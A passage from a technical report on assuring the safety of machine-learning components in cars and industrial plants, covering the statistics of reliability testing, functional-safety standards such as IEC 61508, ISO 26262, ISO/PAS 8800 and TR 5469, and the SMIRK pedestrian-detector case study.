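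A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would pass only about 22 percent of the time. The 275 million miles is therefore a minimum, and Kalra and Paddock calculate much larger distances for more useful questions. Measuring a fleet's fatality rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die if the fleet were as safe as human drivers. To have a good chance of showing that it was 20 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the 100 cars.

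Today's fleets are much larger. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts Waymo's at 4,488 cars. Assuming each car drove 12 hours a day, the fleet would accumulate almost 20 million hours a year. At 25 mph, it would cover 275 million miles, enough for a comparison with human drivers, in about seven months. But engineers require the most critical equipment to have no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To support that claim, the fleet would need about 15 years without a dangerous failure, or about 24 years if one occurred. This target is about 27 times stricter than the human fatality rate at 25 mph.

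### Why better testing does not close the gap

Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies tested at the same time would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. They thought testing more than ten copies would rarely be affordable.

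They also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as the testers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would be harder to find than the last, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

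Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in records from a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had achieved by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, leaving rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

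Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run without failure. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. After t hours without failure, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without failure is one half. An observer would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it would do so for another billion.

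Anyone who claims more than this must be relying on other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence has some value but doubt it can bridge a gap of several orders of magnitude. If an engineer tests software for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million, the engineer must have had almost all of that confidence before the test.

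Using several versions does not avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli take three versions that vote once a second, each with a one in a million chance of failing per vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance of the system failing in an hour is about 1 in 93 million. If they do not, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Suppose instead that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be a thousand times more common than independence would predict, yet engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see one.

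Critics of statistical testing have had some influence on standards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Updates and changed conditions

The rule of three applies to one version of a system under one set of conditions. Fleet operators change the software often and expand into new places. Strictly, the count of hours goes back to zero after each update. If the fleet of 4,488 cars received new software every month, each version would accumulate about 1.6 million hours. With no failures, this would support a claim of at most one dangerous failure in about 550,000 hours, which is about 180 times weaker than the target of one in 100 million.

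Restarting the record from zero after a software change is usually too pessimistic, because most of the software's behaviour may stay the same, but it is hard to say how much of the old record still counts. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Learned components make the effects of a change harder to judge. An engineer can often show that a change to written code affects only one function, but retraining a network to recognise flooded roads may also change how it responds to cyclists, because the same numbers inside the model contribute to both.

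Conditions matter just as much, because a record of safe driving in dry cities is little evidence of safety in floods. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after some failed to avoid floods, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) consider the operating domain too large to test exhaustively. Even a large mileage total can include few miles in rare conditions. If one mile in a thousand involves heavy rain at night, a record of 170 million miles contains only 170,000 such miles.

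The hours in a fleet's record also overlap in the conditions they test. A thousand cars driving through the same sunny afternoon provide good evidence about sunny afternoons, but the formula treats every hour as an independent sample of everything the cars might meet. A flaw triggered by a storm or a particular date could stay out of the record until it affects all the cars at once.

### Getting more from limited evidence

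Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers use their prior confidence without describing it in more detail than they can justify. They state one belief, and the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with it.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure, before the fleet starts driving, that its dangerous failure rate is at most one per billion hours. They want to be 95 percent sure that the rate is at most one per 100 million hours. The method assumes that the rate is exactly one per billion hours if they are right, and just over one per 100 million hours if they are wrong, because the flaw would be hardest to notice there. Under these assumptions, the fleet needs to drive about 83 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 4,488 cars about four years, compared with 15 years under the rule of three.

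Most of that saving comes from the engineers' initial 90 percent confidence. If they were only 50 percent sure, they would need about 327 million hours, slightly more than the rule of three requires. The method is useful because it shows how much the conclusion depends on their judgement. For a learned component without a full specification, 90 percent confidence in one failure per billion hours would be very hard to defend.

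Assessors can also study outcomes more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock counted 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles of human driving. A fleet can show that it matches these rates by driving only 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. To have a good chance of showing a 20 percent improvement, it needs to drive 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. Fleets have now driven far enough for such comparisons. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles have 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers.

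Comparisons of this kind are probably the best statistical evidence available for driverless cars, but they have two weaknesses. First, human drivers do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that includes unreported crashes and raises the human rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. Second, injuries may not predict deaths in the same way for software as for people. A fleet could avoid nearly all minor collisions, because it never gets tired or distracted, and still have a rare flaw that kills several people at once. Similarly, a chemical plant might count how often its shutdown system has to act, but that count may not predict explosions.

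Simulation can supply rare conditions in large numbers, and it especially suits slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision an hour and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion target would take one computer about 32 years, or a hundred computers about four months. The model that sets the reactor's target temperature could be such a system. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to test per decision, and that someone or something also has to check whether each answer was right.

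A simulator can test only the conditions its builders included. If the same team overlooks floods in both the training data and the simulator, the test and the product share a common-cause failure. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among several supplements to road testing, and doubt that even all of them together could establish a driverless car's safety before release.

### What scale gives back

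A rare fault shows up much sooner in a large fleet than in a small one. The data that Littlewood and Strigini cite include faults that each cause an error once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would take an average of 10,000 years to show up in one car driving 12 hours a day, but only a little over two years in the fleet of 4,488.

Corrections also spread quickly. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the flooding problem, every affected Waymo car received an interim software update while the company was still developing a full remedy. No campaign could retrain several thousand human drivers as quickly. The newspaper also mentions data from 170 million driverless miles, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars almost eight years of driving day and night.

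The public bears the risk while the fleet gathers this evidence, and the correction comes too late for the first people who encounter a rare fault. Operators can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. If 1 percent of the fleet, or 45 cars, runs the update for a month without failure, the trial accumulates about 16,000 hours. With 95 percent confidence, this rules out only failure rates worse than about one in 5,400 hours. A trial of this size can catch an obviously dangerous update, but a subtle fault will probably reach the whole fleet.

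### Asking less of the learned component

Designers can avoid much of the testing problem by not requiring extreme reliability from any one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance that assessors should never assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test for that failure rate because, by the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. Other safeguards must provide the rest of the protection.

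Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a separate guard misses one in every 10,000 of those errors. If their failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through once in 100 million hours. Engineers can test each part separately, and the fleet of 4,488 cars drives 30,000 hours in little more than half a day. But if one in ten of the controller's errors has a cause that also makes the guard fail, a dangerous error gets through about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times more often.

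Butler and Finelli's argument implies that engineers cannot establish this independence by testing the two parts together, because that test would take as long as the one they were trying to avoid. Engineers have to justify it from the design instead. For example, a guard that measures distance by radar and applies a fixed braking rule has fewer ways to fail at the same time as a camera-based network than a second network trained on the same images would.

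## What established safety standards assume, and where a learned component breaks the assumptions

Testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for the most critical functions, so safety standards also regulate how engineers develop it. The most general is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as emergency shutdown and railway signalling. It was designed for software that people write to a specification. Many of its requirements work equally well for a learned component, but some have no clear meaning for a model trained on examples.

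### How IEC 61508 works

The IEC's overview of the standard (2022) uses the example of a pressure vessel that could rupture. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which establishes what could go wrong and what a safety function must do to prevent it. In this case, a valve has to open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

Next, they set a risk target. Suppose that without the valve the vessel would rupture and kill someone about once in 10 years, and that the tolerable frequency is once in 1,500 years. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2 (factors of 100 to 1,000). Engineers can assign part of this reduction to other safeguards. If a separate mechanical relief valve provides a factor of 10, the electronic function only has to provide a factor of 15, and SIL 1 is enough.

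The SIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The standard lists techniques for each stage of software development and recommends them more strongly at higher SILs. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) gives a teaching example in which engineers choose techniques for a SIL 3 system, from requirements and architecture to testing and integration. Engineers use these techniques in place of a measured failure rate, which they usually cannot obtain for systematic failures.

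Verification means checking the output of each stage against the output of the stage before. Engineers check the design against the requirements and the code against the design, then test the individual units, the assembled software and the whole system. They often draw this as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right.

The process continues after the system enters service. Intertek's *Understanding the IEC 61508 Lifecycle* (2026) lists operation, maintenance, modification and decommissioning among the lifecycle's phases. Anyone who wants to change the valve's 2.6 bar setting first has to assess the effect on safety, then repeat the steps that the change affects.

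The IEC cites a study by HSE, the British regulator, of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The main cause was a poor specification in 44 percent of them and a change after commissioning in another 20 percent. Design and implementation accounted for only 15 percent. The sample is small, but the findings help explain why the standard puts so much emphasis on specification and change control, both of which are difficult for learned components.

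### Versions for plants, machines and cars

Several industries have their own version of IEC 61508. Process plants use IEC 61511 to design and run their shutdown systems, usually with sensors and controllers that manufacturers developed under IEC 61508. IEC 62061 applies to machinery, and many manufacturers use ISO 13849, which is similar but has its own grades.

The car industry's version is ISO 26262. Engineers score each hazard for the severity of the injuries (up to 3), how often the situation arises (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the grading table, which amounts to adding up the three scores:

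severity + exposure + controllability = 7 (grade A), 8 (B), 9 (C) or 10 (D)

These grades are called automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, and D is the strictest. A hazard that scores below 7 requires only ordinary quality management. The controllability score usually depends on the driver, so automation can raise a hazard's grade without making it more severe or more common. For example, a collision that a driver could easily avoid has a controllability score of 1, which rises to 3 when nobody is at the wheel.

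### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. But a car whose camera and software work as built can still hit a pedestrian in dark clothes at night because the camera cannot pick the person out. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers this kind of harm, along with foreseeable misuse by drivers, under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Under ISO 21448, engineers test known conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual road layout, and search for others, for example in simulation and on the road. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to improve the system or restrict where it may operate.

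Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm describe a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception model could wrongly classify a road as suitable, and the driver might let go where the car still needs steering by hand. Under ISO 26262, they found that this hazard required only ordinary quality management, because the driver remained responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated it 2 for both severity and controllability, which was enough to require further assessment.

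ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. Most errors of learned components are of this type, because the computer correctly carries out the calculation that training produced. But the standard works mainly at the level of the whole vehicle. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) noted that its draft had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed rules for developing software.

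### Five conflicts with ISO 26262

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for every place in the car safety standard where machine learning would need different treatment from ordinary software, and found five.

The standard's definition of a hazard was too narrow to include a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems to drive well. Machine learning also introduces new kinds of faults, such as bad training examples. Salay and colleagues thought existing methods of failure analysis could handle these, since the result is a wrong output for some input, as with most software failures. The failures do take the same form, but engineers have much more trouble predicting which inputs will cause them.

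The other three conflicts concern the development process. Training examples replace the specification. Some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, which leaves no separate parts to assess. Salay and colleagues advised against allowing this. Finally, many of the required techniques assume that a person wrote the code. About 40 percent of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to machine learning at all, including a rule against using the same variable name for different things.

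Later work has resolved some of these conflicts. ISO 21448 covers many of the hazards that the 2017 paper found missing, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 adds a development process for AI in cars. But in 2025 the National Academies still held that a learned component's specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

### Specification and traceability

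ISO 26262 requires a complete specification of what each safety-related part of the software must do. Such a specification is easy to write for "open the valve at 2.6 bar" but may be impossible for "detect pedestrians". Salay and Czarnecki consider the rule that an upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. That rule leaves out someone in a wheelchair and someone half hidden behind another object. A rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall includes nearly everyone, but it also includes postboxes. The computer would also need definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to write.

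They still recommend specifying as much as possible. The height rule can filter out some false detections, and another rule might be that moving a person to one side of the picture must not change the answer. Such rules also apply to pictures outside the training set. But a model could follow all of them and still miss pedestrians, so engineers cannot assume a complete specification for perception.

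Engineers can sometimes set a precise accuracy requirement for other learned components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. The true charge has an exact definition, so engineers could require the estimate to be within, say, 3 percentage points of it.

Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it. For example, a programmer can point to the line that makes a valve open at 2.6 bar. Nobody can trace a requirement to specific numbers among the millions in a neural network, so engineers cannot inspect it in the usual way.

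Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable in these circumstances, giving more weight to those it recommends more strongly. (They count reviews and analysis of the software as verification, separately from testing.)

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50 percent | 52 percent |
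| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the software | 26 percent | 97 percent |

The battery model belongs in the second row, so engineers can still test it thoroughly. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods still apply.

Engineers can still trace requirements to data. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator, and published its full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. For example, they linked the requirement to recognise pedestrians of any size to a requirement for training images of pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away. This link shows that the team collected suitable images, but not that the model learned to recognise pedestrians of any size from them.

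### Test coverage and timing

Programmers measure test coverage partly by how much of the code their tests run. If no test runs the part of a program that handles a broken sensor, the tests have an obvious gap. But a typical image-recognition network runs almost all its code on every picture, so one test gives nearly full coverage but almost no information about how the network will handle the next picture.

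Engineers can measure how much of the operating domain their tests cover. Borg and colleagues varied a pedestrian's speed, direction and position in 616 combinations and repeated each combination with eight human figures, for a total of 4,928 simulated scenes, all in clear daylight. Adding five levels each of light, rain, background and partial concealment would multiply the total by 625, to about 3 million.

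The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. This stops a model from performing well on average while failing in rare, dangerous situations. But it works only if the catalogue contains every important kind of variation, which engineers cannot check before they deploy the system. High test coverage is therefore weaker evidence of safety for learned components than for ordinary code.

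The assumption of predictable timing holds best. Many image networks do nearly the same amount of calculation for every picture. In tests, Borg and colleagues' detector usually took 22 milliseconds and never more than 52, well within the 100 available at ten pictures a second. A car at 70 km/h travels about a metre in 52 milliseconds. Tests can't guarantee that the detector will never take longer, though, especially if other programs share the processor. The timing of language-model agents is much less predictable because it depends on how much text they generate.

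### Independent safeguards and fixed configuration

The requirement for independent safeguards applies unchanged to learned components. In Skoglund and colleagues' battery design, a simple conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature to block charge estimates that could let the battery overheat. The safety requirements can then apply to the monitor instead of the model, and engineers know how to develop such a monitor to a high integrity level. Skoglund and colleagues warn that if the monitor misses any way the model can fail dangerously, the model still has to meet part of the safety requirements.

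The standards also assume that the system in use is the one engineers assessed. A model that keeps learning in use breaks this assumption. If the model has stopped learning, the assumption holds, because engineers can store the model and check that each machine runs an identical copy.

Updates are difficult to assess even for a model that has stopped learning. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining a network can produce a very different internal structure, sometimes even from the same data. Engineers may therefore have to treat the retrained model as a new component. Change control also has to cover the training data, labels and training software, since a change to any of them can alter the model.

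Strict change control discourages updates, but a car on public roads will encounter new kinds of vehicles and signs. The National Academies conclude that systems in such environments need continual retraining. Developers must weigh leaving a known weakness in service against the risk that a hurried update may introduce an unknown one. After an update, the standards usually require repeating the affected steps, which may mean repeating nearly all the tests.

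### A pedestrian detector, from hazard to test

Borg and colleagues' SMIRK system shows how far a pedestrian detector can get through this process. Radar first finds an object on a collision course. If the learned detector recognises a pedestrian in the camera image, and further checks confirm this, the car brakes at full force. The operating domain is a country road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

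The hazard analysis works as it would for any braking system. The car might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the driver can do almost nothing about. If both hazards get the highest scores for severity (3) and exposure (4), unnecessary braking receives grade D because it also scores 3 for difficulty of control, while a missed pedestrian scores 1 and receives only grade B. In a driverless car, a missed pedestrian would also be grade D because there is no driver to brake.

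The team could also allocate safety requirements to the detector. It has to recognise pedestrians once a collision is less than 4 seconds away, and it has to reject objects that do not resemble its training data.

The process stops working at the next step, when the engineers must turn "recognise pedestrians" into something they can check. Since they could not define a pedestrian completely, they set statistical targets, including 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7 percent missed within 50 metres. They did not derive the 93 percent from a tolerable rate of death or injury, but took it from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety cases for machine learning, and checked in tests that it suited their system.

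A 7 percent miss rate meets the target, but it is also unclear how often such a detector would miss pedestrians on the road. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the detector would miss a pedestrian in five images in a row only about once in 600,000 times. But if it misses certain people in every image, perhaps because of their clothes, it could fail to detect 1 pedestrian in 14.

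The rest of the process can continue, but only as a check against these targets. To reduce false detections, the team added a guard, a second learned model that rejects images unlike the training data. They then tested the system on three human figures that they had not used in training:

| Measure | Limit in the tests | Detector alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
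| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sets of five consecutive images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector made too many false detections on its own, but with the guard the system met all four limits, and the team concluded that it had met its requirements. However, the original requirement for consecutive images allowed failures in only 1 percent of sets, and the team tested against a limit of 3 percent. The system failed in 2.3 percent of sets, so it did not meet the original requirement.

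The guard also made the detector miss people 2,762 more times, and 2,546 of those extra misses involved a single figure, a male construction worker. The guard probably rejected him as unfamiliar, since the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. A driver who sees a road worker can still brake, but the same guard could create a serious hazard in a driverless car.

In 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided all but two collisions. In one of those collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hardly slowed down before it hit him. A better detector would not have helped, because there was too little time to stop.

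Borg and colleagues emphasise that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They tested it with only eight simulated people, all upright, and did not design it to recognise people sitting or lying on the road.

### What still applies

Hazard analysis does not depend on how engineers build the software. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, suits learned components particularly well. Analysts using STPA start with the commands in a control loop and work out when each would be dangerous, rather than starting with a part and working out what happens if it breaks, as they would with many older methods.

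For SMIRK, the command is "brake", and it can be unsafe in four ways:

- The system does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- It brakes when there is no reason to.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes before the danger has passed.

Engineers then look for possible causes of each, including an inaccurate model, a dirty camera or a driver who assumes that the car will stop by itself. They can do this without knowing how the network works. In the reactor from earlier sections, engineers using STPA might find that "raise the target temperature" is dangerous while a cooling pump is out for repair. The site could then block the command during repairs, whatever the AI model recommends. But STPA does not give a failure rate, and it cannot show that a model is accurate enough.

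Engineers still have to define a safe state, although the right one may depend on whether a person is driving. When SMIRK's guard rejects an image, the system does nothing and leaves the driver in control. This is a reasonable fallback for driver assistance, but a driverless car needs another, such as slowing down until its sensors can identify the object.

Physical safeguards such as relief valves work as before. Plants can also keep their procedures for managing change, as long as these cover changes to the AI's authority as well as to its software. For example, letting a model set target temperatures that it used to only recommend is a change to the plant, even if the model stays the same.

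### Should learned components perform safety functions?

Some standards discourage using AI in safety functions. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discourages AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. The entry refers specifically to AI for correcting faults, and dates from before deep learning became common. Engineers may still use a technique that the standard discourages if they justify it and their assessor agrees, so *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) overstates the restriction when it describes AI as having been forbidden in industries that follow IEC 61508.

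Machinery and railway guidance is also cautious. An ISO technical report (2021) on machine learning in machinery does not cover safety systems that use AI. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to a European railway software standard would recognise AI's potential outside safety-critical areas.

The case for keeping learned components out of safety-critical systems is that nobody has an established way to show they are safe enough. Commenting on the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify and validate them for safety-critical uses is an open question. The National Academies add that current learned components cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

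Other researchers think engineers can adapt the standards. Skoglund and colleagues would assess the AI model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the rest of the car under ISO 26262. Salay and colleagues suggest stating the purpose of each technique, so that engineers can find an equivalent for machine learning. A rule about variable names, for example, could become a requirement to make the software easier to understand. Borg and colleagues showed that a team can produce a complete safety case for a very limited system, though a complete safety case may still set targets that aren't strict enough.

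Much of the disagreement depends on whether conventional software could do the same job. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers use machine learning for a safety requirement only if they cannot specify it completely and program it. Under this rule, a reactor's shutdown system would use a fixed temperature limit rather than a learned component.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a car could avoid pedestrians by detecting obstacles of any kind, using radar or lidar and conventional software. This is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, but not if a collision is unavoidable and it has to choose between a person and an object. The car might also brake hard for a plastic bag. Engineers could use the conventional system for obstacles very close to the car and a learned detector for earlier, gentler braking. The safety case for the learned detector would then not have to show such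 extreme reliability.

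## What newer standards and laws require of AI in machines and plants

Since 2023, standards bodies and government agencies have published guidance on learned components in machines and plants, and the European Union has passed two laws that will bind manufacturers. Most of the guidance is voluntary, and some is unfinished. It includes a lot about what AI may do inside a single machine, but much less about how fast the AI acts or how many machines run the same model.

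### TR 5469: how close the AI is to the safety function

The most general text is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It gives advice but sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 covers three cases. In the first, AI is part of a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. In the second, AI controls equipment and a conventional safeguard protects people from it, as the reactor's shutdown system does when a model sets the target temperature. In the third, engineers use AI to design a safety function. All three concern protective devices. IEC 61508 gives priority to making the process itself less dangerous, but TR 5469 offers no method for using AI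 to do that.

Engineers classify each use of AI by its usage level, which depends mainly on how directly the AI can affect the safety function. The examples here are illustrative:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A camera system that stops a robot arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model that checks a shutdown sensor for faults |
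| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests extra tests |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that sets a reactor's target temperature |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model that forecasts next month's orders |

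They then assign the technology to a class. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose numbers an engineer sets by hand. Existing standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. A single component can contain more than one class. For example, the library code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

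At levels A to C, a Class III technology has no accepted route to approval, and any model has to finish learning before it goes into use. At level D, engineers can use any class of AI, and the model may keep learning while it runs, because the separation is supposed to protect the safety function. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether a system really belongs in level D.

### Classifying a pedestrian detector and a leak forecaster

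SMIRK, the emergency braking system from the previous section, is at level A1 because it can brake without the driver's approval. Its class is harder to settle because it depends on the assessor's confidence in the safety methods as well as on the technology. Borg and colleagues found extra methods for the parts that existing standards do not cover, including statistical targets and a guard that rejects unfamiliar images, which suggests Class II. But they did not derive their accuracy target from a tolerable level of risk, and an assessor who thinks these methods leave too much risk would have to choose Class III.

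*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed room, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. This takes seconds, whereas a detailed physical simulation takes hours, so operators can act before the concentration reaches 4 percent, the point at which hydrogen can burn and a conventional system shuts the refuelling down.

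Flehmig and colleagues put their forecaster at level D of TR 5469 because the shutdown system works independently of the forecaster. Level C seems a better fit, because the forecaster is meant to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act.

Suppose the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and a leak requires it once every 10 years. It would then fail to stop a leak about once in 10,000 years. If operators learn to trust the forecasts and wait too long to act, the system might be needed once a year. The same system would then fail to stop a leak about once in 1,000 years. Good forecasts would make these failures rarer by reducing how often the system is needed.

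The forecaster and the shutdown system also use the same sensor readings, so one bad sensor could cause errors in both. The forecaster is at an early stage. Flehmig and colleagues tested it on data from hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel, not in a ship, and its average error in concentration was slightly less than twice the sensors' precision.

### What TR 5469 advises about safeguards

TR 5469 describes three ways to protect a system from its learned component: a conventional backup that takes over, limits on what the component may command, and several models whose outputs the system compares. It advises against assuming that a human supervisor will reduce the risk enough, because people can also add risk. In its example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice, and the driver, who has not noticed the ice and does not understand why the car slowed, takes control.

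TR 5469's advice on redundant networks is less convincing. Butler and Finelli's calculations imply that no feasible amount of testing could confirm, at very low failure rates, that two networks have no common cause of failure, though engineers may argue this from analysis and simulation. TR 5469 also recommends using different kinds of sensor, which is a sounder basis for independence.

Flehmig and colleagues regard TR 5469 as an initial guide that leaves gaps. A more demanding successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is in preparation. A technical specification may contain requirements that an assessor can check, though it ranks below a full international standard. BSI, the British standards body, says that the third part of TS 22440 gives examples of how to apply the guidance, and that a joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing the series. The group's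 functional-safety experts come from the IEC subcommittee in charge of that field, which should help.

The comment period on the committee draft of the third part of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project record. Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. The committees must resolve the comments before publishing it, so for now engineers have only the advice in TR 5469.

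### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published its specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. ISO uses a PAS, or publicly available specification, when an industry needs a text before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm without a malfunction.

The main addition is a development process for the learned component and its data. Engineers start with a safety requirement for the vehicle, then work out what the component must do to meet it and what data they need to train and test it. They manage the data much like software, with requirements, checks and controlled changes. They also have to argue that the finished component is safe enough and plan how to monitor it after the cars are sold.

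This gives engineers a way to respond to a failure like SMIRK's with the construction worker. They could trace the failure to a missing requirement for people in work clothes, collect images of them, retrain the models and repeat the tests. But ISO/PAS 8800 does not give a figure for how often a detector may miss a pedestrian, so manufacturers have to choose and defend one.

### AMLAS and the safety case

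AMLAS, the University of York method that Borg and colleagues used, guides engineers through building a safety case for a learned component. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) break a safety case down into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For a pedestrian detector, the claim might be that it recognises people reliably enough within 50 metres in daylight. Test results are evidence, and the argument must include reasons to believe that the people in the tests resemble the people the car will meet.

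AMLAS has six stages:

1. Engineers define what the component does in the larger system and where it will operate.
2. They turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. They specify and collect the data, and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and record why they chose its design.
5. They test it on data that the developers did not use.
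6. They install it in the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

Each stage produces part of the argument and its evidence, and a problem at one stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. If a detector passes stage 5 but misses people at dusk once in the car, the engineers might have to restrict the operating domain or collect more data. The method makes weak steps easier for an assessor to find but does not strengthen them.

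Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on a stable design and known ways of failing, and that modern AI often has neither. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds its system on another firm's language model may also have no control over updates. If the supplier changes the model, the plant's safety case describes a model the plant no longer uses. Lee and colleagues propose updating the safety case continually, but they tried this on a government system for evaluating tenders, not on a machine that can injure someone. The traditional approach fits much better for a small model that a manufacturer trains and stores itself, as in SMIRK.

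### Guidance for plants and infrastructure

Plants and utilities received guidance of their own on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the computing that monitors or controls physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles, which in short are:

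- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to train staff to use it.
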